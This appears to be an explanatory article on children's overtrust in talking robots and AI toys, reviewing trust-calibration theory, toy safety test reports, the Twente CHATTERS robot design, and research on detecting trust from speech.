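# Children's trust in conversational robots: measuring overtrust and lowering it

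## What it means for a child to trust a robot too much

Suppose a ten-year-old doing geography homework asks a talking robot for the capital of Australia, and the robot answers "Sydney" instead of Canberra. The child has little reason to suspect a mistake, since yesterday's answers were right and the robot uses the same friendly voice whether it is right or wrong. The child writes down Sydney and goes on to the next question.

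Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a machine's reliability warrants. Engineers and psychologists first studied it in pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, and later in people who deal with robots. Children are a special case because they are still learning whom to believe and often cannot check an answer. As one remedy, researchers have proposed a robot with a sense-think-act loop, which estimates how much the child trusts it, checks whether that is too much, and changes its behaviour if so. Designers of such a robot have to define "too much", which requires several distinctions.

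### Talking robots and toys in 2026

A conversational robot listens to a child's speech and replies aloud. Some are used in laboratories and schools, but families can now also buy one as a stuffed animal. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes a $120 panda, one of seven chatbot toys that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested for its yearly toy safety report. CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids* (2026) reports that the new toys use generative technology similar to ChatGPT's. Three of the four toys in PIRG's 2025 report relied in part on a version of ChatGPT, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, although OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT for use by children. Toy makers can easily get access to such models. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that PIRG's testers needed only an email address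 and a credit card to sign up as developers with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and that on three of the platforms they built a simulated AI teddy bear in under 15 minutes each.

In a typical design, one program turns the child's speech into text, a large language model composes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. A language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A false sentence can be as likely as a true one, and unless the maker adds a search or a check, the robot doesn't compare the reply with a source of facts. Mishearing the child adds more errors. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, judged 27% of the replies in its toy tests unsuitable for children. That figure doesn't measure factual errors, but Common Sense Media also reported inaccurate responses and trouble with voice recognition.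 *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises NBC News tests in which some toys struggled to spell "apple".

### Trust, reliance and the fit between them

The usual vocabulary comes from research on automation at work. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance can therefore differ from trust, as when a child who trusts the robot asks a parent anyway because the parent is sitting there, or a child who doubts it copies its answer because school starts in five minutes.

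Trust in a machine is calibrated, or appropriate, when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's capability overtrust, and they link it to misuse. Their examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See call trust that falls short of capability distrust, though it is now often called undertrust. It leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

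Calibration concerns the overall level of trust. Lee and See distinguish it from resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the machine's performance produces only a small change in trust. They also describe two ways trust can be specific. A child whose trust is functionally specific believes the robot about multiplication but doubts it about history. A child whose trust is temporally specific adjusts it as the robot's reliability changes from moment to moment. This matters for two of the toys PIRG tested in 2026, whose safety filters became less reliable as a conversation went on, according to Daily Voice. A parent who tried one of these toys for a few minutes would see the filters only when they were most reliable.

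A hypothetical example shows why a good average level of trust is not enough. A robot answers ten homework questions and gets eight right. Anna accepts all ten answers, Ben accepts eight picked at random, and Clara accepts only the eight right ones.

| Child | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Ben | 8 | 6.4 on average | 1.6 on average |
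| Clara | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Ben accepts 80% of the answers from a robot that is right 80% of the time, so his reliance is perfectly calibrated on average. But it has no resolution, because he is no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Of the 45 ways he could reject two of the robot's ten answers, 28 reject two right answers and leave him believing both errors, as Anna does. Only one rejects both errors. Clara also accepts eight answers, but all of hers are right.

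The same arithmetic holds for any robot. If it is right with probability *p* on each of *n* questions, and a child accepts a random share *a* of its answers, the child accepts *a*(1 − *p*)*n* wrong answers on average. That number is zero only if the robot never errs or the child accepts nothing. A robot that only made Anna more suspicious would make her behave like Ben. To behave like Clara, a child needs some clue about whether a particular answer is right: knowledge of the subject, a second source, or a sign of doubt from the robot that actually coincides with its mistakes.

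Anna's ten acceptances do not prove overtrust either. She may think each answer has an 80% chance of being right and still write down all ten, because an answer that is probably right is better than a blank. *Overtrusting robots* (2021), a review by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes a study by Salem and colleagues in which participants rated a robot as less reliable and trustworthy when it behaved erratically. They still complied with its requests, including odd ones that damaged property or leaked information, so counting compliance alone would have missed the drop in trust.

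### Trusting a device and trusting a friend

The homework example concerns trust in information, a child's readiness to accept what a source says as true. Aroyo and colleagues call this epistemic trust and distinguish it from pragmatic trust in a robot's physical abilities. They add that epistemic trust partly depends on trust in the source's intentions and integrity, and that some people believe robots have both.

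Researchers who study children and robots distinguish technological trust, the belief that a device works correctly and reliably, from interpersonal trust, the kind a child has in a friend who can keep a secret. In *Technological and interpersonal trust in child-robot interaction*, van Straten and colleagues (2018) examined whether children make this distinction themselves. Just after interacting with a robot, 87 children aged 7 to 11 said how much they trusted it and why. Some of their reasons concerned technological trust, some concerned interpersonal trust, and others cited the robot's technological properties as grounds for interpersonal trust. A hypothetical example of the last kind is that a robot can keep a secret because it isn't programmed to share it.

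The researchers concluded that the children did distinguish between believing what a robot says and trusting it as a friend, but those mixed answers suggest that the first can strengthen the second. If the reverse is also true, a child who likes a robot as a friend may believe what it says about Australia. Campaigners have a similar worry about toys. In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay lists "false trust and friendship" among the possible harms to young children.

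The study was exploratory, and the reason a child gives afterwards may not be what moved the child at the time. Later, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, developing a questionnaire that touches on trustworthiness, control and emotional comfort. Their analysis, which ended with a subsample of 85 children, supported a single dimension of trust. Both results can be right, because the questionnaire's topics are not the two kinds of trust that van Straten and colleagues looked for. Children may give quite different reasons for their trust even if it rises and falls as a whole.

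### How trust grows

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust technology, which a child already has before meeting the robot. Situational trust is the trust a person forms in one system by using it. Ragone and colleagues expect high dispositional trust to lead to overreliance and low dispositional trust to lead to early rejection. The evidence that Lee and See collected from adults is more mixed. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. One explanation Lee and See offer is that trusting people adjust better to what a machine can and cannot do. So a child who tends to trust technology will not necessarily overtrust a robot. Disposition also matters most at the start, while the situation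 is ambiguous, and less as the person gains experience.

In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) studied how overtrust develops in 110 adults aged 18 to 53. The participants imagined a 28-day safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Every day they chose between an entertaining jungle trip and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and call for help. The robot fed the cat reliably for three weeks. In the fourth week it failed on three days in a row, longer than the cat could survive without food.

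Average trust on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.0 before departure, 7.2 after one week and 7.8 after three. Checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third. In the end, 64 of the 110 imaginary cats died, and trust dropped to 3.4. Warning participants in advance had little effect. Those who first watched a video of the robot botching a meal started with an average trust of 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who saw it succeed, but after a week of good service the averages were 6.8 and 7.6. Neither the video nor bad customer reviews significantly changed how many cats survived.

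These people may not have overtrusted the robot. After 21 successes in 21 days, a standard estimate (Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record) puts the chance of another success at 22 in 23, or about 96%. Ullrich and colleagues concede that a critic might call the design unfair, since anybody would trust a machine with such a record, but they reply that real technology also fails rarely and after long stretches without trouble. The cat was also fictional, and people might check more often on a real one. The experiment does show that the participants' own good experience soon outweighed what they had seen or read beforehand.

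The process could go further for a child with homework. The participants who made the drive saw whether the robot had fed the cat, but a child can't tell that the robot has named the wrong capital city until a teacher marks the page. If nobody corrects the error, the child remembers it as another success. Ullrich and colleagues also suspect that people generalise too readily from tasks a machine handles well to tasks it does not. A child could therefore trust a robot too much on history because it is dependable at multiplication.

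### What remains unclear in the concept

The paper by Aroyo and colleagues grew out of a September 2020 workshop where 25 participants from fields including law, philosophy and robotics tried to define overtrust. They found it hard to state necessary and sufficient conditions, but agreed that the word covers cases where people expect more of a robot than it can do. One participant found it strange to place trusting relationships on a scale where trust can exceed an optimum. The workshop led to a six-point research agenda, and the first point is to define overtrust. Two other points cover how deception contributes to overtrust and how seeing human qualities in machines contributes to it, especially in children and other vulnerable people. The remaining three cover who is responsible for what in the places where overtrust arises, how liability law should divide the risk, and how to teach people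 to notice misplaced trust.

The disagreement has practical consequences, because whether the child who wrote down Sydney overtrusted the robot depends on the definition. For Lee and See, the child overtrusts if their confidence is higher than the robot's accuracy. Wagner and colleagues, whom Aroyo and colleagues quote, define overtrust as a misunderstanding of risk, in which a person underestimates the chance of a mistake, the loss it would cause, or both. By that definition, a child who knows that the robot sometimes errs and that the homework carries no marks may be judging quite well. Ullrich and colleagues count any use of a system beyond its capability, whatever the user thinks, so a child who doubts the robot but copies from it in a hurry also overtrusts. A robot that used this last definition to detect overtrust would only have to monitor what the child does with its answers, while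 one that used Lee and See's would have to estimate what the child believes.

Compliance is not bad in itself. Aroyo and colleagues discuss a finding by Gaudiello and colleagues that people tend to change their answers to match a robot's suggestions. When a robot tutor is right, this is how a pupil learns. Aroyo and colleagues place the case at the borderline of overtrust because well-founded trust can turn into unfounded trust.

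### The harm of trusting too little

A child can also lose out by trusting a robot too little. Ragone and colleagues note that children may stop using an AI tool after a single error, even when it is helping them learn. Suppose the robot that gets eight out of ten answers right makes its first mistake on the third question, and the child then stops using it. The child avoids one more wrong answer but misses six right ones. If a parent or a book can supply those answers, the child loses only some time, but a child with no other help won't get them at all.

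A child's low trust in a robot is undertrust only if the robot is more reliable than the child believes. Klein (2026) reports in *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* that Common Sense Media advises parents and teachers to keep AI toys away from children under 5 and to use "extreme caution" with those aged 6 to 13. A child who doubts the facts offered by a toy that cannot spell "apple" is well calibrated. The same doubt towards an accurate tutoring robot would lead the child to reject good answers, so a robot that tries to lower a child's trust needs a fair estimate of both its own accuracy and what the child believes.

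## The Twente search robot: a design for sensing and lowering a child's trust

In 2021, researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands proposed a robot that would estimate a child's trust during a conversation and try to lower it when it was too high. Their project, CHATTERS (Children and AI: Talking Trust and Responsible Spoken Search), ran from 2019 to 2023, according to the University of Twente's *Child-Robot Media Interaction*. The university's partners were the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision, which has a media archive and a museum, and the company Wizenoze. CLICKNL's *Child in conversation*, a page from one of the two funders, gives the budget as €550,000. Two doctoral students divided the research, with Thomas Beelen studying the conversation between child and robot and Ella Velner studying voice and trust, according to CHATTERS's *The PhD students* (2021).

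### A robot that helps children search

The project began with the trouble children have finding information online. Beelen, Velner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does your robot know?* that children make spelling and typing mistakes and know fewer words to search with. Voice assistants remove the typing, but they usually treat each question separately, so the child can't ask follow-ups and has to fit all the context into one sentence.

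The Twente robot would remember what the child had said, suggest searches and ask about anything unclear. In an example from *Let's talk about it* (Beelen, Truong and colleagues, 2021), a child asks where the giants come from, and the robot checks whether the child means the Giants baseball team. The child says no, just giants, and the robot offers a video about them.

The researchers designed the robot for children aged 10 to 12, who are starting to reason logically but still have limited reading and writing skills. They gave it a body because they expected a physical robot to engage children and attract attention in a museum. The museum, Sound & Vision, had a slightly wider age range in mind. Its *Kinderen in gesprek met media* describes an autonomous robot that would talk about media with visitors aged 8 to 14 and show them material from the archive.

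A robot like this can also pass on false information if it misunderstands the question or finds a web page that is wrong. Beelen, Velner and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Conversational Robots with Children during the Pandemic*, consider it infeasible for a machine to moderate online information by itself. They also expect children to form social bonds with a robot, which would add interpersonal trust to the technological trust a child might have in a computer.

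In February 2022, the researchers saw how much children want such a bond when 69 children aged 11 to 13 at a Dutch school, working in 18 groups, designed homework robots. The worksheet described a robot that finds information, but many groups drew a companion. The five most common words for the robot's character were smart, funny, helpful, kind and social. In one storyboard the robot offers a hug to a child who looks sad, and in another it calls the user "bestie". Beelen and colleagues suspect the pandemic may have increased the children's need for company. Some worksheets contained memes and jokes, so some groups may not have taken the task seriously. Still, a robot built to these wishes would encourage the kind of bond that made the researchers worry about trust.

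The 2021 proposal concentrates on overtrust. Beelen and colleagues argue that a child who trusts the robot too little will look for the information elsewhere, while a child who trusts it too much may rely on something false. However, their reason for building the robot is that search engines and voice assistants serve children badly, so a child who rejects a correct answer may not find it elsewhere.

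### The loop, step by step

In *Speaking of Trust*, Velner, Truong and Evers (2021) propose that the robot estimate a child's trust from the child's speech. They intend the sense-think-act loop to raise trust that is too low and lower trust that is too high.

Suppose the robot answers "Sydney" to the child who asked for the capital of Australia, and the child says "okay" at once and goes on to the next question. If the robot's software treats such a quick reply as a sign of high trust, and the answer came from a website with a poor record, the robot tells the child that it isn't sure about Sydney and that an atlas would have the answer. If the child's next reply suggests more doubt, the robot stops intervening.

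Beelen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot tells a child what the earth looks like, detects overtrust and then expresses uncertainty. They would model the uncertainty on how people speak when they're unsure of a fact. Children trust nice-looking robots more, but they rule out changing the robot's looks because it can't sensibly do that halfway through a conversation. They also rule out deliberate mistakes, which would probably lower trust but could be unethical. They leave open which behaviours would work.

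The proposal does not discuss a timing problem. The robot hears how a child reacts to an answer only after giving it, and by then the child may have written down "Sydney". To undo the error, the robot has to return to that answer and cast doubt on it. If it only sounds less certain from then on, the error remains and the child may doubt later answers that are right.

### Measuring trust without stopping the conversation

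For the first step, the robot needs a measure that works while the child is talking. Velner and colleagues sort trust measures into three kinds.

Subjective measures are self-reports, such as questionnaires. Researchers normally collect them after the interaction, too late for the robot to use them. They also depend on the child understanding the questions and answering honestly, but children tend to give the answers they think adults want.

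Active objective measures record a choice that the experimenter has prompted. In the investment game, a player hands some money or tokens to a partner and may lose them, get them back or earn more. The amount invested measures the player's trust. The player doesn't have to describe any feelings, but the game has to be built into the interaction, so a child asking about volcanoes would have to stop to play it.

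Passive objective measures come from behaviour that occurs anyway, so a computer can record them without interrupting the interaction. Velner and colleagues mention heart rate, the distance a person keeps from the robot, and the words the person and robot share. They chose speech because a child has to speak to use the robot, and proposed to analyse what children say, when they say it and how it sounds.

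Passive measures suit a robot in mid-conversation well because it doesn't have to ask questions. But to find out what a fast reply or a raised voice indicates about trust, researchers have to compare it with a questionnaire or a choice made by the same child. Any errors in that questionnaire or choice carry over to the passive measure. For example, if children flatter the robot on the questionnaire, a program trained on their answers will learn to predict flattery rather than trust.

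In one pilot session, a robot with a neutral face and a monotonous voice gave a child wrong answers. The child reported not trusting the robot, but when asked about following its answers in a quiz, said, "if the robot says so, it must be true". Beelen and colleagues think the child may have wanted to please the researchers, and they suggest that behaviour might reveal more than a questionnaire. If the child meant both statements, a robot that measured only the child's trust in it would have measured low trust and done nothing, although the child was ready to accept a false answer. The loop therefore needs an estimate of the child's trust in information, preferably in the answer the robot has just given.

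### Judging whether trust is too high

The second step is the least developed part of the design. Velner and colleagues picture trust as a spectrum from undertrust to overtrust, with appropriate trust in the middle, but they don't explain how the robot would find that point. A rating scale from "not at all" to "completely" can't locate it, because a trust score of four out of five isn't directly comparable to an accuracy of 80%.

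One way to fill the gap is to express both quantities as probabilities. Let *t* be how likely the child thinks it is that the robot's answer is right, and *r* how likely it is to be right. Let *m* be a margin that allows for small or uncertain differences. The robot intervenes when

*t* − *r* > *m*

If the child is 90% sure of an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, the gap is 30 percentage points, so a robot with a 20-point margin intervenes. If the answer has an 80% chance of being right, the gap is only 10 points and the robot carries on.

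**The child's trust, *t*.** Researchers could play a quiz with many children and, after each answer, ask the child how many out of ten such answers would be right. A program could then learn which features of speech go with high and low numbers. Recording only whether the child accepts the answer would be easier, but a child can accept an answer without being sure of it, as Anna might.

**The robot's reliability, *r*.** The robot has to hear the question correctly and then answer it correctly. If it hears 90% of questions correctly and gives the right answer to 80% of those, it is right about 72% of the time, assuming that a misheard question always leads to a wrong answer. Its makers could measure both rates for each subject in advance. During the conversation, the robot could refine the estimate by checking whether several websites agree, or whether a language model gives the same answer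 when asked several times. Agreement suggests but doesn't prove that an answer is right, since websites copy from one another and a model can repeat the same mistake.

A robot that used an average value of *r* would often misjudge a child's trust. Suppose it gets 95% of multiplication questions right but only 55% of history questions, and a child who asks equal numbers of both is always 85% sure of its answers. The child's trust is 10 points above the robot's average accuracy of 75%, so a robot with a 20-point margin never intervenes. If the robot used a separate value of *r* for each subject, it would find that the child trusts it 10 points too little on multiplication and 30 points too much on history. It could then express doubt only about history, improving both the resolution and the average level of the child's trust.

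Even then, the rule fails when the robot is confidently wrong. If the robot puts the chance that Sydney is the capital at 95%, and the child is also 95% sure, the estimated gap is zero and the robot does nothing, although both are mistaken. Better sensing of the child's trust would not help, because the error is in *r*.

With a good estimate of *r*, the robot could tell every child how likely each answer is to be right, without measuring trust or analysing anybody's voice. This would give all children the clue they need to separate probably right answers from doubtful ones. Measuring trust would be useful if children stopped listening to constant warnings, or if warnings put cautious children off good answers, because the robot could then warn only the children who seem too trusting. The CHATTERS proposals do not compare these two designs.

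**The margin, *m*,** determines how often errors in the two estimates set off a needless intervention. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points for *t* and 10 for *r*. The estimated gap then has a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points. The table gives the chance that the robot intervenes after any one answer, for a child whose trust is exactly right and for one who trusts it 20 points too much.

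| Margin | Well-calibrated child | Child who overtrusts by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 87% |
| 10 points | 29% | 71% |
| 20 points | 13% | 50% |
| 30 points | 5% | 29% |

With no margin, the robot would cast doubt on half of its answers to a child who already trusts it correctly. A margin of 30 points nearly stops this, but the robot then misses most cases of moderate overtrust. The right margin depends on how much harm each mistake would do. It should be small when a child asks whether a berry is safe to eat, because a needless warning does little harm, but it can be larger for a pub-quiz question.

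### The quiz with two robots

The group needed recordings of children who trusted a robot and children who did not. In June 2021, Beelen and colleagues tried to get both by recording 30 children aged 10 to 12. Each child played a quiz with a robot designed to seem trustworthy and with another designed to seem untrustworthy. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran the experiment by video call. The robot was in front of a camera in a separate room, and the child sat at a laptop with the call on the left of the screen and a questionnaire on the right.

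Beelen, Truong and colleagues describe how the quiz worked in what appears to be the same experiment, although they call it a pilot and report 35 children. The robot suggested an answer to each question, and the child decided whether to endorse it, which gave the researchers an active, objective measure of reliance. They chose trivia that children were unlikely to know, so that the children would have to rely on their impression of the robot. Questionnaires covered trust in the robot and how likeable, knowledgeable and intelligent it seemed, and the researchers interviewed each child after the child had met both robots.

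The children trusted both robots highly. Beelen and colleagues conclude that the differences between the robots in behaviour and appearance may have been too small. Their 2022 account gives no average ratings, statistical test or count of endorsed answers, so readers can't tell how much the children's trust in the two robots differed. An experiment in which 30 children each meet both robots has about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference equal to half the standard deviation of the children's individual differences, and could easily miss a smaller one.

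The choice of questions may also have weakened the contrast. The untrustworthy robot in the pilot session gave wrong answers, but a child who doesn't know the trivia can't recognise a wrong answer without being told the right one. None of the group's descriptions of the quiz mentions such feedback. Without it, the child could have judged the robot only by its face and voice. If the children rated both robots kindly to please the researchers, the questionnaires may also have hidden a real difference.

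The result was a setback for the sense-think-act loop, because a program that learns to recognise low trust needs examples of it. If the children trusted both robots, their speech to the supposedly untrustworthy one is mostly another sample of high trust, even if the researchers label it as low trust. The group still searched the recordings for signs of trust, and in 2024 Velner and colleagues published an exploratory study of such signs in children's speech to robots.

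### What the children knew about bad websites

The children interviewed knew that "bad information" and "bad websites" exist. When the researchers asked what a robot should do about them, the children suggested using websites known for expertise on the topic or comparing several sites. One child suggested relying on the order of search results, which is a weaker safeguard because a high-ranking page can still be wrong.

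The children disagreed about whether a robot could recognise a bad website. One child thought robots were still in development and might learn to do it in the future. Several said a programmer could give the robot this ability. Beelen and colleagues think this answer shows a fairly profound understanding of how people make robots.

That understanding doesn't necessarily make a child more careful. A child who believes that a programmer has taught the robot to avoid bad websites has a reason to trust its answers more. This could help explain why children who knew about false information online still trusted both robots, although the 2022 account does not link individual interviews to trust ratings. To judge the robot well, a child would also need to know whether its programmer had added such a check and how often it fails.

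Most of the children who used voice assistants did so for fun, such as music and jokes, and some also looked up information. Others found typing easier. Two children avoided voice assistants because the devices might listen in on conversations. A robot that records children's speech to estimate trust could provoke the same distrust over privacy, even if all its answers were correct.

Halfway through the study, the researchers began asking children how a video call compared with meeting the robot in person. Of the 15 who answered, six expected meeting in person to be more fun and five thought it might make them more nervous. One compared it to the difference between talking to the king on Zoom and in real life. Most had never met a robot, so they were guessing. But if they guessed right, children's trust over a video call may differ from their trust in a museum, where the robot stands in front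 of them. Nervousness would also interfere with the loop, since it can change a child's voice without changing their trust.

### A robot out of its usual context

After the quiz, Beelen and colleagues looked for a stronger way to lower trust. Earlier research had identified a robot's context as a prominent influence, so they considered deliberately mismatching the context and the interaction. They also suggested building this mismatch into the loop to reduce overtrust. They give no example, but researchers could introduce a robot as a kitchen helper and then have it answer questions about the Roman Empire, so that the child might wonder how a kitchen helper knows Roman history.

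In an experiment, this mismatch could work better than a flat voice, because it gives the child a reason to doubt the robot's knowledge. It is harder to use in a robot that responds to the child's trust during a conversation, because children usually learn what a robot is for before the conversation starts, and the robot can't move from the museum to a kitchen when its estimate of the child's trust rises. The robot could mention its purpose, for example by telling the child that its makers built it to discuss television and that its knowledge of ancient Rome is poor. If that is true, the child learns where the robot is unreliable, but an invented mismatch deceives the child and lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike.

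### What became of the design

The group planned further work in the museum, where CLICKNL expected children to meet several experimental versions of the robot. The CHATTERS website has an invitation to a study there but no results. The University of Twente's list of Beelen's publications includes a 2024 paper on a conversational robot for a cultural heritage archive, another 2024 paper on whether conversation leads to better searches, and a 2025 paper on how a robot's suggestions help children search. On trust, it includes *Children's Trust in Robots and the Information They Provide* (2023) and the 2024 study of children's speech.

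These later papers continue both halves of the project, helping children search and measuring their trust, but none of their titles mentions a mismatched context or a robot that lowers trust during a conversation. There appears to be no published test of the context idea or of the complete loop. It was also uncertain whether children themselves saw a benefit in conversation. *Robot-Supported Information Search* (Sharma, Beelen and Truong, 2023) compared styles of interaction and found no strong overall preference among children, although some preferred different styles for different tasks.

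An unpublished test would most likely be in a doctoral thesis. Beelen's list, which runs to 2025, doesn't include a thesis. Velner's University of Twente page doesn't either, but its publications stop at 2023, so a later thesis may exist.

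## Estimating trust from how a person speaks

To estimate trust during a conversation, the Twente robot would use what a child says, when the child says it and how it sounds. Velner and colleagues call these dialogue, interaction and vocal cues. Each cue has many possible causes besides trust. The researchers planned to examine all three together because they expected the cues to complement one another.

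### What the child says

People in conversation tend to adopt each other's words, which linguists call lexical alignment. Velner and colleagues cite a 2008 study of text chats in which Scissors, Gill and Gergle found that people who trusted each other often used the same words. Suppose a robot tells a child that volcanoes release magma. If the child asks where the magma comes from, the child has adopted the robot's word and perhaps accepted its explanation too. A child who asks about "the hot stuff" may be less convinced, or may not have caught the new word.

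Alignment is so common that its presence alone is weak evidence of trust. In *Lexical Alignment is Pervasive Across Contexts in Non‐WEIRD Adult–Child Interactions*, Chieng, Wynn and colleagues report it in conversations between adults and school-age children. The amount varied with the context, so a robot would need a baseline for a chat about volcanoes before it could classify a child's alignment as high or low. It would also have to recognise when repetition expresses doubt, as when a child repeats the robot's answer, "Sydney?", in disbelief.

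The robot can also cause the match by adapting its speech to the child's. In a 2019 experiment with 86 children aged 3 to 8, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal had a robot do this to test whether it would help children learn, since such mimicry accompanies rapport between people. If a search robot adapted its vocabulary in the same way, it would share more words with the child even if the child's trust stayed the same.

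The type of utterance is a second dialogue cue. "Are you sure?" is a fairly clear sign of doubt, while "okay" suggests acceptance. But a shy child may say "okay" despite having doubts, and a curious child may ask more questions because the first answer was convincing.

### When the child answers

Response delay could indicate trust, because a child who doubts "Sydney" may stop to think, while one who accepts it can go straight on to the next question. Velner and colleagues cite a 2012 model by Elkins and colleagues in which an on-screen agent estimates trust from the duration of a user's response, the user's voice and demographic details.

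A long delay can also mean that the question was hard, or that the child is shy or busy writing down the answer. Boredom is a worse problem for detecting overtrust, because a bored child may say "okay" at once to end the session sooner. The robot would classify this as high trust, although the child may not have listened to the answer.

Velner and colleagues also expect turn-taking, or how speakers alternate in a conversation, to reflect attitudes such as trust. A child might interrupt because the robot's answer seems wrong, but also out of excitement or because the robot paused and seemed to have finished. Technical delays can make interruptions harder to interpret. In the 2021 Twente quiz, for example, the children talked to the robot over a video call, where a slow connection can lengthen a pause.

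### How the voice sounds

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and speed of speech. In *A Study on the Manifestation of Trust in Speech*, Gauder, Pepino and colleagues (2021) note that people change their prosody when they talk to listeners who may not understand them, such as infants and foreigners. They slow down, pause more and vary their pitch more. They also pronounce vowels more distinctly. Earlier research found similar changes when people talked to computers that made mistakes, so Gauder and colleagues expected people who distrust a machine's abilities to change their speech in these ways too.

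However, when a child talks to a robot, slow, careful speech may indicate low technological trust even when the child's trust in information is high. The child may speak slowly because the robot keeps mishearing, yet believe every fact it gives.

Earlier studies found some evidence that voices reflect trust. According to Gauder and colleagues, Elkins and Derrick (2013) found that during interviews with an on-screen agent, variations in people's pitch over time were related to their trust. Waber and colleagues (2015) studied nurses handing over to colleagues. The emphasis in the outgoing nurse's speech, a combination of pitch, loudness and speed, was related to how much that nurse reported trusting colleagues. Velner and colleagues caution that this link may hold only when people first meet or after someone has broken their trust.

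Pitch also rises with excitement or nerves, and a shy child may speak softly to everyone. To separate these causes from trust, researchers need recordings of the same person talking to a machine they trust and to one they do not.

### Adults and a virtual assistant

Gauder and colleagues, most of them at the University of Buenos Aires, created Trust-UBA, a collection of speech recordings from 84 adults who used a virtual assistant to answer factual questions in Spanish. Nearly all the participants were from Argentina. Fifty, with an average age of 24, came to a laboratory, and the other 34 took part over the internet.

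Each person completed two series of 18 questions. Before one series, the researchers said that earlier users had given the assistant 4.9 stars out of 5, and before the other they said 1.4. The highly rated assistant made no mistakes, while the poorly rated one gave wrong answers to six of the 12 difficult questions. The errors were meant to raise doubt without making the assistant seem useless. For example, it put Barcelona 1,000 km from Madrid, about twice the real distance. It always got the six easy questions right, such as how many days there are in a week.

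After each answer, participants wrote down what the assistant had said, rated their confidence in it and gave the answer they believed. Most rated the reliable assistant higher. Participants also adopted its answers more often, even though the comparison included only difficult questions that both assistants had answered correctly. The ratings alone would be weaker evidence, because the star scores indicated what participants should think of each assistant. But participants who rated the two assistants further apart also differed more in how often they adopted each one's answers (a correlation of 0.50 among 33 people), so the method seems to have changed trust as well as politeness.

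The difference was hard to hear. After struggling with the task themselves, the researchers hired ten psychologists. For each of the 50 laboratory speakers, these experts listened to two sets of recordings and chose the set they thought was addressed to the less trustworthy assistant. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.116, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they chose each set about equally often, two experts agreed on roughly 56% of the speakers, compared with 50% for two people guessing.

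A computer program did better under favourable conditions. The researchers measured 16 features of each recording, covering speed, pitch, loudness and the resonances that distinguish vowels. They trained the program on all speakers but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every speaker. The program had to identify which assistant the person was addressing, from either a single question (about five seconds of speech) or a whole series of questions. The table shows the percentage it got right, compared with 50% for guessing.

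| How the researchers adjusted the measurements | Single question | Whole series |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 49% | 58% |
| For the speaker's usual voice | 53% | 66% |
| For the speaker's usual voice and the question | 55% | 76% |

The researchers emphasise the best result, 76%, but it comes from only 19 speakers and 38 series. If the series are treated as independent, the uncertainty range is about 61% to 87%. To adjust for a speaker's usual voice, the program needed recordings of that person with both assistants. A robot meeting a child for the first time has no such recordings, so its accuracy would be nearer the top row of the table. The loop also needs an estimate after each answer, and for single answers even the fully adjusted program was close to guessing.

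Three features were enough to reach 76%: speaking speed including pauses, typical pitch, and how the pitch moved at the end of an utterance. The speakers with the largest differences mostly talked faster and at a higher pitch to the reliable assistant. An earlier paper on the collection, *Trust-UBA* (2020), also found that, of 16 speakers examined, the four with the clearest differences spoke faster to the highly rated assistant. Tiredness or boredom is unlikely to explain these differences, because the order in which people met the assistants varied and Gauder and colleagues found no sign that it affected the program's predictions.

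The program then did no better than guessing on 12 more laboratory speakers and 11 internet participants, and retraining it on those groups didn't help. The 12 laboratory speakers had rated the two assistants almost equally, with an average difference of 0.07 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.84 among the original 19. Their trust may have changed too little to affect how they spoke. Another possibility, which would be worse for the method, is that the program had learned quirks of the first 19 speakers. The sample is too small to tell which explanation is right.

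### Adults who suspected a lie

In *Believe It or Not*, Levitan and Hirschberg (2022) used far more speech, with 8,009 utterances from 340 interviewers recorded in an earlier experiment on lying. Pairs of strangers sat on either side of a curtain. The interviewer asked 24 biographical questions, such as whether the interviewee had ever broken a bone, and the interviewee lied in response to half of them. Interviewers earned a dollar each time they judged an answer correctly and lost a dollar each time they were wrong, so they had a reason to record what they really believed.

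Levitan and Hirschberg analysed the first thing an interviewer said after each answer. They compared 12 features and corrected for the number of comparisons. Interviewers spoke for longer after answers they believed, and their typical loudness was higher after answers they disbelieved. They also tended to speak faster after answers they disbelieved, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

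With so many recordings, a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The test result for duration implies an average difference of at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the differences followed a bell curve, a difference of that size would mean that around 58% of interviewers spoke for longer when they believed the answer and 42% spoke for less time. A robot that relied on this cue would misread many individuals, even though the average difference is real.

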